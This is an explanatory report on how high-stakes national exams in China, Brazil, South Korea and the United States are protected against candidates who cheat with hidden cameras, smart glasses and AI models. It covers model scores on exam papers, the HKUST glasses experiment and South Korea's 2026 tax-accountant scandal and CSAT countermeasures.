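# Securing high-stakes national exams against AI assistance

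## What are high-stakes national exams, and what did AI change about cheating in them?

A high-stakes exam is a test whose result alone largely decides whether a person enters university or may practice a profession. Countries with many more applicants than good university places tend to rely on such exams, partly because a single test is hard to dispute when candidates face the same conditions and family connections cannot improve the mark. In China, proposals to give universities more freedom to choose students have so far failed because of worries about fairness, which past scandals had increased, according to the digest of Caixin's *China's Decade-Long Quest to Ease the Pressure on Pupils From an Exam* (2025). The fairness of these exams depends on candidates working unaided. With a hidden camera and a capable AI model, a candidate can now get answers without the accomplice or stolen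 paper that cheats used to need.

### The exams

China's gaokao, the national university entrance exam, is the largest of them. About 12.9 million people took it in June 2026, down from 13.35 million the year before, according to Xinhua's *12.9 mln Chinese take 2026 college entrance exam to chase dreams* (2026). It lasts two to four days, depending on the candidate's subjects. Everyone takes Chinese, mathematics and a foreign language. According to *gaokao reform reflects focus on STEM*, candidates in 23 provinces also take either physics or history, plus two of politics, geography, chemistry and biology. The papers mix multiple-choice questions with written answers, and the maximum score in most provinces is 750.

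University admission follows almost mechanically from the exam score. Students have about a week after learning their scores to submit an ordered list of universities and programs, according to *From Scores to Careers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The government's computers then go through the candidates from the highest score to the lowest and give each one the first program on their list that still has room. There are no application essays. Each province has its own quota of places, so a score indicates a student's chances of admission only within that province. In 2019, a science student needed 696 points to enter Peking University from Hebei and 665 from Shanxi, on identical papers, according to *Accessibility to Higher Education and Inter-regional Mobility* (2026).

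According to Chen and colleagues, about two-thirds of the 2024 candidates could not expect an undergraduate place. Many of them still go on to vocational colleges. *Just Above the Exam Cutoff Score* (Jia and Li, 2021) reports that 81% of 2018 candidates got into some kind of college, and under 5% got into one of the top hundred or so.

Brazil has two kinds of entrance exam. One is the Enem, the national secondary-school exam, for which a federal institute called Inep is responsible. Under this year's rules (Inep, 2026), candidates answer four tests of 45 multiple-choice questions each and write an essay in Portuguese, over two Sundays in November. A university may use the result as its only admission criterion, as one route among several, or as part of a wider assessment, and the score also counts toward government student aid. Terra's *Enem 2026 começa a ser aplicado neste domingo* (2026)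 reported 5,051,345 confirmed registrations, 2.3 million of them from students in their last year of school. O Dia (2026) reported that absence reached 36% on the second Sunday, four percentage points more than on the first, which means roughly 3.4 million people sat the first day.

A vestibular is an entrance exam that a university sets for itself. The University of São Paulo selects students through one called Fuvest. According to Brasil Escola's *Fuvest 2027* (2026), more than 106,000 people were due to sit the first phase on November 1, 2026, competing for just over 8,100 places. The first phase is multiple choice, and candidates who clear the cutoff for their chosen course go on to a second phase of written answers.

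South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test, the CSAT or Suneung, is held on one Thursday in November, from 8:40 a.m. to 5:45 p.m. Most of its questions are multiple-choice. In 2026 it had 551,864 applicants, 1,312 test centers and about 75,000 proctors (invigilators), or about one proctor for every seven applicants, according to The Korea Herald's *Over half million students take Suneung amid AI cheating concerns* (2026). Universities also look at school records, so the CSAT decides less on its own than the gaokao does, but the country treats it as a national event and halts takeoffs and landings for 35 minutes while candidates listen to the English recordings.

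Bar exams control entry to the legal profession. In the United States, each state admits its own lawyers and sets its own pass mark, and tens of thousands of law graduates take a bar exam every year. The traditional format lasts two days and combines 200 multiple-choice questions with essays and practical drafting tasks. States that share the Uniform Bar Examination set the pass mark between 260 and 270 on a 400-point scale, and everyone who passes gets the same license regardless of score.

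### A place or a pass

The gaokao, the Enem, the vestibular and the CSAT are entrance exams, which rank candidates for limited places. A bar exam is a licensing exam, which sets a minimum standard for a profession. The difference matters for security because it changes how much help a cheater needs.

Medicine at the University of São Paulo drew 76 candidates per place, according to Terra's *Fuvest 2027* (2026). The mark needed for admission depends on how everyone else does, so nobody knows it in advance. A weak candidate who wants a place through hidden help needs that help on most of the questions, for hours, and again in the written phase. On a bar exam, the state fixes the pass mark beforehand, so a candidate who would fall slightly short alone needs only a handful of extra correct answers. Getting more help than that would add risk and gain nothing. The resulting score is unremarkable,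 so no one has much reason to check it.

The contrast is easy to overstate, though, because an entrance exam also rewards a strong candidate for a few extra points. Jia and Li measured this reward by surveying about 40,000 graduates of 90 Chinese colleges between 2010 and 2015. They compared people who had scored up to 20 points above the government's cutoff for elite colleges with people who had scored up to 20 points below it. The two groups should have similar ability, so a later gap between them most likely comes from the cutoff. Those above it were 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to have attended an elite college, and their first job offers paid 5.2 to 9.7% more.

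A multiple-choice question on the gaokao's mathematics paper is worth about five points, so a good student who gets hidden help on three or four questions can gain a valuable advantage and still score close to what her teachers expected. Her cheating is harder to notice than that of a student who jumps from the bottom of the class to the top.

Cheating also harms different people depending on the exam. Someone who cheats in an entrance exam takes a place from an honest candidate, who will probably never find out. Cheating in a licensing exam takes nobody's place, but years later it harms clients whose lawyer lacks the knowledge that the license certifies.

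### When cheating took other people

Before AI, most organized cheating took one of three forms. The simplest is impersonation, in which a stronger student sits the exam under the candidate's name. The impostor has to get past an identity check, and the candidate has to find, pay and trust the impostor. Impersonation still happens. Before the 2026 gaokao, the Chinese education ministry announced campaigns against it and the sale of cheating devices, according to Guangming Online's *12.9 mln Chinese students to participate in annual college entrance exam* (2026).

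Exam papers can also leak before the test. In 2009 thieves took the paper for Brazil's Enem from a printing works and offered it to a newspaper. Its journalists alerted the ministry, and the government called off the exam days before it was due. To prevent leaks, South Korea kept about 500 question writers and reviewers and 280 administrative staff in isolation for some 40 days before the 2026 CSAT, according to The Korea Times' *CSAT exam writers to be released after 40 days of isolation* (2026). They could not leave or use communication devices, and they went online only to research questions.

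Licensing exams reuse questions, so a thief can also steal them by taking the exam. The owners of a test-preparation company in Florida did this with the state's teacher certification exams, according to Baek (2022), who manages test security at the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes much of the American bar exam. From 2016 until their arrest in December 2020, the owners took the exams repeatedly to collect questions and directed employees and others to do the same. A court sent one owner to prison for ten months and the other for four.

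In the last form, a helper who has the questions solves them during the exam and sends the answers to a candidate by phone or hidden earpiece. In 2004, South Korean police uncovered groups of students in Gwangju who had shared CSAT answers by mobile phone, and searched phone companies' records of text messages sent during the exam to find more.

The Gwangju case also shows the method's weakness. Helpers expect money or favors, so a ring tends to serve several candidates at once, and each additional candidate is another person who may talk. Investigators who catch one member can follow payments and messages to the others. A helper's mistake may also put the same wrong answer on several answer sheets. When a state suspects cheating, the NCBE can compare candidates' multiple-choice answers statistically and report how similar they are, Baek writes.

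### What the AI model replaces

An AI model can replace the person who helps a candidate cheat. If a device on the candidate's body can send the model an image of the question and return an answer, the candidate doesn't need a clever friend, an impostor or an advance copy of the paper. Current models answer exam questions well enough for this to work. According to Open Magazine's *Why South Korean education minister resigned over exam cheating scandal* (2026), the top scorer in South Korea's 2026 tax accountant exam has admitted to cheating with a miniature camera, a smartphone and AI.

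The change happened quickly. Baek's article on bar exam security, from the winter of 2022–2023, gives careful advice on identity checks, random seating and having enough proctors to watch the restrooms, but Baek mentions AI only once, in a footnote. As the article went to press, two law professors had posted a paper testing whether an AI program could answer the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, and Baek remarks that this raised further questions about the security of exams taken at home.

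AI mostly makes cheating harder to investigate. Isolating the question writers protects the paper until the exam begins, but a candidate with an AI model doesn't need it before then. The candidate can also act alone and tell nobody, so there may be no accomplice to confess for a lighter sentence or fall out with the others over money. Investigators can still look for the device in the room and the signal it usually sends out, and the AI company may have a record of the request. They can also try to trace who sold the equipment, although AI smart glasses (glasses with a camera, microphone, speaker or display that can pass what the wearer sees to an AI model) are a legal consumer product with many innocent buyers.

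### Four terms for judging a check

Testing specialists describe an exam in terms of its validity and reliability. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is meant to measure. A mathematics paper with long, convoluted word problems loses validity if slow readers who are good at mathematics do badly on it. Reliability is the degree to which a candidate would get the same score on an equivalent exam. If a student scores 610 on one version of a paper and 540 on another a week later, without having learned or forgotten anything in between, the exam is not very reliable.

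Hidden AI help makes exam scores invalid but can leave them reliable. A candidate who relies on the same model through the same device may well get the same excellent score twice, so consistently high marks are less reassuring than they used to be.

The other two terms describe a check for cheating. Sensitivity is the share of actual cheaters that the check flags. If 10 of 1,000 candidates carry a hidden device and a search at the door flags 8 of them, the search has a sensitivity of 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest candidates that the check flags. If the search also flags 20 of the 990 honest candidates, perhaps because of hearing aids or metal buttons, its false positive rate is about 2%.

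Of the 28 people the search flags, 20 have done nothing wrong. At the scale of the CSAT, it would flag about 11,000 honest students at a false positive rate of 2%.

Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because the cheaters a check misses don't appear in any statistics. Baek cites a 2017 survey of 300 American college students in which 86% admitted to having cheated in some way, and 97% of those said they had never been caught. The survey covered cheating in school generally, so it is a poor guide to cheating in a guarded national exam, but it suggests that a low number of detected cases doesn't mean there are few cheaters. An exam authority can only guess at a check's sensitivity unless it measures it by sending in testers with planted devices.

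### Where an exam authority can act

To counter a candidate who cheats alone with an AI model, an exam authority can search the room and everyone entering it for cameras, phones, earpieces and radio signals. It can watch candidates through proctors in a hall or through remote proctoring, which supervises them at home by webcam, microphone, screen capture and locked-down software. After the exam, it can use score forensics, which looks for signs of cheating in answers, marks and response times. For essays, some institutions add an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Governments and AI companies can restrict AI services during the exam, which doesn't identify cheaters but may stop hidden devices from reaching a model. The authority can also change the exam so that a smuggled answer earns fewer marks, for instance by having candidates explain their reasoning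 aloud to an examiner, but this takes far more staff time per candidate and makes consistent marking harder.

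## How well do AI models do on these exams, and what must a hidden device manage?

The strongest AI models now do about as well as very good candidates on most national exam papers, so poor answers no longer deter cheaters. Most of the difficulty in cheating now lies in using a hidden device to photograph the question, send the picture to a model and get the answer back without anyone in the room noticing.

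### Scores on real papers

Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, got full marks on the 2026 gaokao mathematics paper, according to PulseAugur's *Tencent's Yuanbao LLM scores perfect on Gaokao, aids college applications*, which does not describe how the paper was marked. Two years earlier, in June 2024, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave the gaokao's Chinese, mathematics and English papers to seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. All seven did fairly well in Chinese and English but failed mathematics, according to Liu (2024), *Chat GPT-4o, Six Other AI Chatbots Flunk China’s College Entrance Math Test*. The best total was 303 out of 420, and GPT-4o scored 296, according to Global Times' *AI models get poor score when tackling gaokao questions*. The laboratory found that the models remembered formulas well but could not apply them flexibly.

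In 2025, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, tested its Seed1.6-Thinking model on the whole exam, using the papers set in Shandong province. Experienced teachers marked the written answers. The model scored 683 out of 750 with humanities subjects and 648 with sciences. When ByteDance repeated the chemistry and biology papers with better images of the questions, the science total rose to 676. For comparison, Peking University required 665 points from Shanxi's science students in 2019, though on different papers. Image quality matters for exam security because the same model scored 28 points lower when it saw the questions less clearly.

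Results in South Korea have varied a lot by model. In December 2025 Kim Jong-rak's team at Sogang University in Seoul gave ten models 20 of the hardest CSAT mathematics questions and 30 problems from university exams in Korea and abroad. Five foreign models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 76 and 92 out of 100, while the best Korean model scored 58. A full CSAT paper also contains many easier questions, so the models would probably score higher on one.

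Nunes and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 correctly answered 87% of the multiple-choice questions on the 2022 Enem. Inep published the exam after the model's training had ended, so GPT-4 could not have memorized it. The Enem's scoring takes the difficulty of each question into account, so 87% does not convert directly into a mark. The result is also for a model that is now more than three years old.

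In the best-known bar exam result, from the same year, Katz and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination. OpenAI said this put it around the 90th percentile. Martínez objected in 2024 that the comparison group contained many people who had already failed once. He estimated that the model was below the 69th percentile of a more typical group and near the 48th among those who passed. The dispute matters little for a licensing exam's security, since 297 is well above every state's pass mark.

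The models may have seen similar questions before, which casts doubt on all such scores. Chemists at Peking University tried to rule this out. Nearly a hundred staff and students, some of them olympiad gold medalists, adapted 500 questions from difficult exams and research papers, according to Huanqiu's *一场特殊的“期中考”*. The team then tested leading models against 174 second-year chemistry students from the university, whose chemistry department is one of the most selective in China. The students averaged 40.3%, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 38.5%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

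Models can also read diagrams and printed questions from images, which cheating with a hidden camera depends on. In *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* (2025), Jiang, Lu and colleagues ranked models on Chinese-language questions that combine pictures and text. GPT-5 came first with 91% accuracy, and GPT-4o scored 84%.

### The Hong Kong test

Most of these tests gave the model a clean copy of the exam paper. In December 2025, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) instead had a student sit a real exam wearing AI smart glasses. Meng Zili, an assistant professor there, had the idea when he noticed a student's stylish glasses while supervising an exam. CNN's John Liu reports in *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero* that those glasses turned out to be ordinary.

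Meng ran the project with Zhang Jun, a professor of electronic and computer engineering. The fullest account is Wen Wei Po's *AI眼鏡自動答題 考試制度受衝擊！僅30分鐘考贏95%學生* (2026), for which a reporter interviewed both researchers. The team compared commercial glasses and AI models on image capture, display and response time. They chose glasses with a display in the lens and linked them through a phone to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The exam was the final for a third-year undergraduate course on computer networks. When the student looked down at the paper, the glasses photographed it and displayed answers on the lens, which the student copied out. The student did not speak or press anything.

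The glasses, using GPT-5.2, scored 92.5 out of 100 in 30 minutes, which placed them in the top five in a class of more than 100 students. The class averaged 72, and the best student scored 97.5 but took three hours. GPT-5.2 got full marks on the multiple-choice questions and on every written question that fitted on one page. It earned most of the points on questions that ran over a page break, but lost some because the camera could not capture the whole question at once. Some correct answers used material that the course had not taught, which an alert marker might notice.

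Meng told the newspaper that he had expected a high score, since current models can handle almost any exam short of a mathematics olympiad. He was surprised by how well the system coped with blurred and incomplete photographs. The scores above also suggest that the model was already good enough and that the engineering work went into getting the question to it.

The test left out most of what makes cheating risky. The student had no penalty to fear, and neither Wen Wei Po nor Liu describes a proctor trying to catch the wearer. A candidate whose university place depends on the exam has to look natural while copying answers off a lens for hours, with people walking past. Liu reports that proctors in Taiwan noticed a candidate for a top medical school staring oddly at the paper, inspected the student's glasses and found that the frame was giving off heat.

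The experiment was also a single sitting by one student, so it cannot show how often such a system fails. The researchers had been developing their system since mid-2025, and a student who buys glasses a week before an exam would probably get worse results. But a cheater does not need to finish in 30 minutes. Someone with three hours can wait several minutes for each answer, so slower equipment would have done nearly as well.

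HKUST followed the experiment with a study of defenses in the summer of 2026. Its staff compared two consumer models of glasses and tested six detection methods on the one that posed the greater threat. According to the university's summary, the most reliable defense at present depends mainly on people. HKUST recommends strict device bans, patrols that watch how candidates behave, and physical inspection of frames. The full report, dated August 2026, requires an HKUST login, so other exam authorities cannot easily see how each method performed.

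### The four links

Any hidden set-up must capture the question, reach a model, get a correct answer and return it to the candidate. If any step fails, the candidate gets no help with that question. *AI-Assisted Devices in University Written Examinations* (2026) describes much the same steps and calls them a cheating pipeline.

| Link | What can go wrong for the cheater | Countermeasures that attack it |
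|---|---|---|
| Capture the question | The camera is found, or sees only part of the question | Searches, inspection of glasses, proctors, questions that are hard to photograph whole |
| Reach a model | The device has no connection, or its signal gives it away | Phone bans, signal detection, blocking of mobile networks |
| Get a correct answer | The service refuses, or the model is wrong | Limits on AI services during the exam, questions that models answer badly |
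| Return the answer | Someone sees or hears the device, or notices the candidate's behavior | Searches for earpieces and displays, proctors watching posture and gaze |

Searching candidates at the door is valuable partly because one pair of glasses may both capture the questions and deliver the answers. Limits on AI services work without anyone entering the exam room. During the June 2026 gaokao, for example, Chinese companies switched off features such as solving a problem from a photograph, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese tech giants turn college admissions into latest AI battleground* (2026). Remote proctoring is weak against both capture and delivery, because the candidate controls the room and the webcam shows only part of it.

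Score forensics and AI-text detectors do not break any link in the chain, so they can still detect cheating when every earlier check has failed. Oral follow-up questions do not break a link either, but they make the delivered answer less useful to the candidate.

Because all four links have to work, modest failure rates compound. If each link works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four work on about 66% of questions (0.9⁴), which gives about 30 usable answers on one of the Enem's 45-question tests. That might be too few for a weak candidate who wants a medical place, but even an unreliable device could get a law graduate over a pass mark.

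Real failures are not independent. A proctor who confiscates the glasses ends the help for the rest of the exam, and probably ends the candidate's exam too. Checks on the equipment are therefore more powerful than checks that only spoil some answers.

How much a determined authority can achieve here is disputed. *AI-Assisted Devices in University Written Examinations* argues that a closed-book exam can no longer show that anyone is competent, including honest candidates, because supervisors cannot tell unaided work from a machine's. Thomas Corbin, who studies wearable AI at Deakin University in Australia, told Liu that he saw no way to keep exams reliable. Deakin researchers also warn that glasses, earbuds, rings, pendants, watches and hearing aids may be impossible to keep out, according to Times Higher Education's *‘No defence’ against wearable AI in exams, researchers warn* (2026).

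Both arguments come from research on university assessment, where exams are frequent and supervisors rarely search anyone. The preprint's claim is explicitly about non-invasive supervision, and its author used product descriptions and reviews to judge how hard each device is to detect, without buying or testing any. A national exam authority can demand more than a university department can, and Liu reports that officials required screening of all glasses at the 2026 gaokao. The pessimists are probably right about an ordinary university final with two supervisors at the front of the hall, but their evidence doesn't show whether smart glasses would go undetected if staff inspected every pair by hand.

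### Models that need no network

So far, most hidden help has depended on a remote server, as it did in the Hong Kong test. That is why limits on AI services, blocked mobile networks and searches of company records are useful.

A model that runs on the candidate's own phone creates no mobile traffic to block or detect, involves no company that could refuse to answer, and leaves no record on anyone else's server. A phone in a pocket still has to exchange data with a camera and a display, usually over a short-range radio link, which a detector inside the room might pick up. Physical searches for the hardware work equally well wherever the model runs.

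Models small enough to run on a phone have improved quickly. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values its developers adjust in training. The largest models need racks of specialized chips, but a model with four billion parameters can be compressed to about two gigabytes, which fits on a recent phone. In August 2025 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released a model of this size that scored about 81% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. A year earlier, GPT-4o, running in a data center, had failed gaokao mathematics. Since the Qwen model is more than a year old, phones can now run models at least as capable.

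Contest scores on clean text may overstate how well a small model would do on an exam photographed by a hidden camera. Small models tend to know fewer facts, which lowers their scores more in law or history than in mathematics, and they generally read poor photographs less accurately than larger models do.

Models small enough to run on a phone are also slow. A reasoning model may write several thousand words of working before it answers a hard problem. If a phone produces 15 words a second, 3,000 words take more than three minutes. The 90 questions of one Enem Sunday would then take about five hours, or roughly the whole sitting, and the phone would run hot throughout. Easier questions need less working, so this is closer to an upper limit than a typical figure. Still, it suggests that a phone-sized model is more useful to a candidate who wants a few answers than to one who wants all of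 them.

Glasses have much less room for a battery and chips than phones do. Makers already advertise glasses that run AI models on the device, and Nie's *AI眼镜产品集体亮相消博会 引领科技消费新风潮* lists such models among the features on show at a Chinese consumer fair in April 2026, where one pair of ordinary-looking glasses weighed 49 grams. However, early buyers complain of overheating and short battery life, according to Firstpost's *How Chinese students are using smart glasses to cheat in exams*. Students at Hong Kong Metropolitan University who built captioning glasses for people with hearing loss moved the processing onto a server to reduce delay, heat and battery drain. For now, running a strong model without a network therefore still requires a phone or a similar second device, so staff searching candidates at the door have two devices to find.

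### How common the glasses are

As more people wear AI glasses, a pair looks less surprising in an exam hall. Estimates of the market differ widely, mainly because research firms count different products. IDC put worldwide shipments of smart glasses at 14.8 million in 2025, according to Firstpost. Omdia counted 730,000 AI glasses with displays that year, 8.4% of all AI glasses, according to CnTechPost's *Global AI glasses shipments surge as China market accelerates* (2026). That implies a total of about 8.7 million. Meta, which makes its glasses with Ray-Ban, sold more than seven million pairs, Liu reports.

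Estimates for China differ even more. IDC counted 2.46 million smart glasses shipped there in 2025, up 87% in a year, according to CnTechPost's *China smart glasses shipments surge 87% to 2.46 million in 2025* (2026). Omdia's figure for AI glasses in mainland China was just under one million. NIQ's *AI智能眼镜行业报告2026* (2026) puts retail sales at 289,000, up from 33,000 in 2024, and forecasts more than 700,000 for 2026. IDC's total includes audio-only glasses, which have no camera to photograph a question, so the lower figures are a better guide to the risk in an exam hall.

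A display also matters, because glasses without one have to speak the answer, which is riskier in a silent room, or pass it to another device. Most pairs sold worldwide have no display, and IDC (2026) expects shipments of such glasses to grow from about 13.6 million in 2026 to 27.3 million in 2030. But in China, by NIQ's count, models with displays rose from 22% of sales in the third quarter of 2025 to 60% in the first quarter of 2026.

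Candidates can also rent smart glasses, which people in China offer for the equivalent of $6 to $12 a day, according to Tangermann's *Students Renting Smart Glasses to Cheat on Tests*. Sales figures therefore understate how many candidates could wear them on exam day.

If NIQ's forecast for 2026 is right, stores will have sold about one million pairs of smart glasses in China since the start of 2023, or roughly one for every 1,400 people. If the 12.9 million gaokao candidates owned them at the same rate, they would have around 9,000 pairs. Owning a pair would be weak evidence that someone intends to cheat. An exam authority can ban the glasses from the room without judging intent, but its staff then have to tell them apart from the ordinary glasses that millions of candidates need to read the paper.

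## What happened in South Korea in 2026?

On November 15, 2026, four days before South Korea's university entrance exam, the CSAT, the top scorer in the national tax accountant exam confessed to cheating with a miniature camera and a generative AI model. To keep hidden AI out of the CSAT, proctors inspected every candidate's glasses, and the government made nearly every phone in the country sound an alarm three times to expose any that candidates had kept. By the day after the exam, 111 candidates had been found with forbidden electronics, but supervisors had caught only five of them using a device.

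### The glasses cases and the tax accountant

In May, supervisors caught three candidates wearing AI glasses in certification exams for electrical and fire-protection engineers, and they later caught two more in an English test, according to *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble* (Jung, 2026). The education ministry told local education offices to ban the glasses from exam rooms. By mid-November, there had been 12 cases involving AI devices in national exams that year, according to *국가시험 AI 부정행위 총 12건…고득점자 전수조사 대상* (이데일리, 2026).

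No supervisor noticed the cheating that led the government to change its policy. The tax accountant exam is a licensing exam with a multiple-choice stage in April and a written stage three months later. A 34-year-old candidate surnamed Han answered 159 of the 160 first-stage questions correctly, scoring 397.5 out of 400. He then scored 663 out of 800 in the second stage and finished top overall, according to *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung, 2026).

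Other candidates found the marks hard to believe. Han scored a perfect 100 in introductory tax law, while the average candidate scored 30.18, according to iNews24's *'AI 부정행위' 세무사 수석, 경찰 출석* (2026). His second-stage average was 82.875, against a pass line of 49.75. He had written online about how he prepared, Open Magazine reports. On November 13 the government promised to look into the suspicions, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't vows zero tolerance against cheating with AI glasses* (2026).

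Han at first denied cheating. On November 15 he confessed in a video on his lawyer's YouTube channel and turned himself in to the police. He admitted getting answers from an AI model in both stages of the tax accountant exam and in the first stage of the certified public accountant exam.

Unlike the student in the Hong Kong experiment, Han risked a penalty in each of his three sittings. Two proctors were on duty in the tax accountant exam room, iNews24 reported, and neither caught him. He scored 159 out of 160, so his equipment is unlikely to have failed often, even if he knew many of the answers himself.

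He was exposed because he scored 33 points above the second-stage pass line and finished first, which brought him public attention. The case is strong evidence that the method can work in a supervised national exam, but it is almost no evidence of how many other people have used it to pass narrowly.

### Four days to prepare

The presidential office held an emergency meeting on the day of the confession and ordered a review of all national qualification exams and device checks for every CSAT candidate. The next day the education minister, Choi Kyo-jin, told lawmakers that proctors would inspect every pair of glasses. He refused to postpone the exam because a delay would disrupt students even more, according to *South Korea checks every pair of glasses after AI cheating scandal* (Stan, 2026).

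The presidential office suggested thermal cameras, but officials soon thought they were unlikely to be used because of privacy concerns. South Korean law bans jamming phone signals and searching a candidate's belongings without consent.

The prime minister announced the final plan on November 17, two days before the exam. Kim (2026), in *Glasses and shirt buttons will be examined to stop cheating*, lists its main parts. The government added 8,400 supervisors. Candidates had to put their glasses on the desk for inspection and hand over every electronic device, and failing to hand one over counted as cheating whether or not they used it. Proctors covered shirt buttons with stickers in case one hid a camera, and could use metal detectors on anyone who behaved suspiciously. Global AI chatbot companies agreed to help with investigations after the exam, for instance by looking into queries containing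 photographs of test pages.

The government also decided to use its disaster-warning system to search for phones.

### How the emergency alerts worked

South Korea normally reserves this level of alert for emergencies such as a large earthquake or war. Mobile networks broadcast the message to every connected phone, so the sender doesn't need a list of numbers. The alarm lasts about ten seconds and is loud even on a muted phone, so it can alert proctors in an exam hall that somebody nearby has kept one.

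This takes much less staff time than searching people. One message covered every test center at once, and proctors only had to listen for ringing phones. The main drawback was that phones also rang across the rest of the country.

The alert sounds only on phones that are switched on and connected to a mobile network. Smart glasses, miniature cameras and wireless earphones generally have no mobile connection of their own, so they do not receive it. They often depend on a phone, but the alert reveals that phone only if someone hears it. To detect devices the alerts might miss, the education ministry stationed extra proctors at every center to monitor Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals.

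The government had publicly scheduled the first alert for just before the exam, so it was more likely to catch forgetful candidates than determined cheats. Officials therefore considered sending additional alerts without warning. An interior ministry official said of these, "If the time is known, there would effectively be no point," according to The Korea Times' *Korea considering unannounced disaster alerts during CSAT to catch AI-assisted cheaters* (2026).

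The first alert went out at 8:30 a.m., ten minutes before the exam began, and exposed 31 candidates. The second, at 2:21 p.m., exposed 11, and the third, at 2:57 p.m., exposed 12. If the exam followed the CSAT's timetable from recent years, the second alert came during the break after the English paper and the third came a few minutes into the next test.

The second alert, at 2:21, exposed 11 phones, and the third exposed 12 only 36 minutes later. This suggests that each alert missed many phones, because the third should have found far fewer than 11 if the second had exposed most of the phones still in the building. Some of the phones found by the third alert may have been off at 2:21, or may have rung where nobody could hear them. Nobody knows how many phones stayed hidden through all three alerts.

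### Why the totals changed

On the evening of the exam, the education ministry reported that 98 candidates had broken the rules on electronic devices, and the next day it raised the figure to 111. An official explained in The Korea Times' *Over 110 caught with illegal electronic devices during CSAT* (2026) that the first figure covered only the first four of the exam's five periods. *98 CSAT test-takers caught in cheating crackdown* (Jung, 2026) breaks down the earlier total, which makes it possible to trace the 13 extra cases.

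| How the candidates came to light | November 19 | November 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | 31 | 31 |
| Second alert | 11 | 11 |
| Third alert | 7 | 12 |
| Other means, including Wi-Fi monitoring | 44 | 52 |
| Caught using a device | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 98 | 111 |

Wi-Fi monitoring probably contributed little. On exam day it accounted for only two of the 44 cases that came to light by other means. The ministry added eight cases to this group overnight, so Wi-Fi monitoring found at most ten of the 52.

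A third set of figures came on November 27, in a report to the National Assembly. IANS's *Exam misconduct cases in S. Korea rise 70 pc* (2026) gives a total of 474 violations as of November 25, up from 279 the year before. This total is much larger because it covers every kind of misconduct, including many offenses that involve no device. It includes 112 cases involving smart devices, up from 31, and 51 involving other electronic devices, down from 53.

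The 112 and the earlier 111 are so close that they probably cover nearly the same candidates. The match may not be exact, because the total in the exam-day announcement included some "other electronic equipment".

### More cheating or more searching?

The 474 violations are weak evidence of AI cheating, because the largest share of the increase came from people who kept writing after the final bell.

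| Type of violation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing after the final bell | 25 | 127 |
| Smart devices | 31 | 112 |
| Other electronic devices | 53 | 51 |
| Answer-sheet rules in the fourth period, and all other misconduct | 170 | 184 |
| Total | 279 | 474 |

The last row combines two categories because the changes IANS reports for them are inconsistent with the 2025 total. The 170 is 279 minus the sum of the other three rows.

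Writing after the bell accounts for 102 of the 195 additional violations, and smart devices for 81. Late writing does not require AI, and its fivefold rise in one year most likely means that proctors enforced the rule more strictly, under national scrutiny and with thousands of extra supervisors in place. The same strictness must have raised the number of devices they found.

The alerts, a method the government had adopted just before the exam, raised the smart-device count further by exposing 54 phones. Without those phones, the count would be about 58, still nearly double the previous year's 31, but the extra supervisors could account for that increase. The number of other electronic devices stayed steady, which is a little puzzling because a more thorough search should have found more of those too. Perhaps the publicity persuaded honest candidates to leave their electronic watches at home.

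Having a phone is also much weaker evidence of cheating than using one. The first alert sounded before the exam started, so the 31 people it exposed could not yet have photographed a question. Some may have planned to cheat, and others had probably forgotten a phone in a coat or bag. The rules treat both as violations, which makes them easy to enforce but makes the total number of violations a poor estimate of cheating.

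Supervisors caught five people using devices. One in South Chungcheong Province used smart glasses, and one in Gyeonggi Province had a miniature camera and wireless earphones. The other three used smartphones, two of them in restrooms. The ministry later filed criminal complaints against six candidates, and by then the number who had photographed questions in restrooms had risen to three.

Much of the new security targeted glasses and buttons, but half of the most serious offenses involved a phone in a restroom. Proctors were supposed to inspect every pair of glasses before the exam, so the candidate in the smart-glasses case either got them past the inspection or brought them out afterward.

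The 112 smart-device cases come to about one for every 4,900 registered candidates, and at least that many candidates broke the device rules. The count can't be used to tell whether AI cheating rose between 2025 and 2026, because the search changed so much at the same time.

Choi Kyo-jin resigned as education minister on Sunday, November 22, three days after the exam, and Vice Minister Choi Eun-ok became acting minister. The scandal had begun in a different exam, however, the one for tax accountants, which is run by the Human Resources Development Service of Korea, an agency under the labor ministry.

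### The review of 528 qualifications

The labor ministry and its agency are reviewing every national qualification exam held in 2026. Korea Pro's *South Korea widens AI exam cheating probe as fairness concerns grow nationwide* (2026) reports that the review covers 528 categories. Newspim's *정부, 국가자격시험 전수조사 착수* (2026) reports that 491 are technical qualifications, such as the engineering certificate exams where supervisors caught people with AI glasses. The other 37 are professional exams.

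Officials cannot investigate everyone who passed. They start with people who scored far above the average or passed both stages of an exam in a single year, according to Segye Ilbo's *생동차·평균 대비 고득점 '의심사례' 검증* (2026). They then plan to analyze suspects' communication records from the day of the exam. A record of phone activity during the test would be much stronger evidence than a high mark, but phone companies would need to have kept the data for exams held as far back as the spring.

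The method would probably pick out another Han, but some of the people it selects will be honest candidates who are very good. Passing both stages in one year is difficult, and strong candidates work for years to do it. Korea Pro identifies the central problem as proving misconduct without penalizing honest candidates. Critics quoted in the Segye Ilbo headline use a Korean phrase for acting too late, literally writing a prescription after the patient has died. A review that begins with high scorers will also miss anyone who used AI to reach an ordinary pass.

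The ministry was still describing the review as work in progress on November 24, and press reports up to December 4 give no findings.

Meanwhile, the agency tightened controls on its own exams, starting on November 21 with the licensing exam for security instructors, who train and supervise guards. Supervisors recorded six violations among the 11,554 candidates (Jung, 2026, *Korea to raise ban for AI cheaters on licensing exams*).

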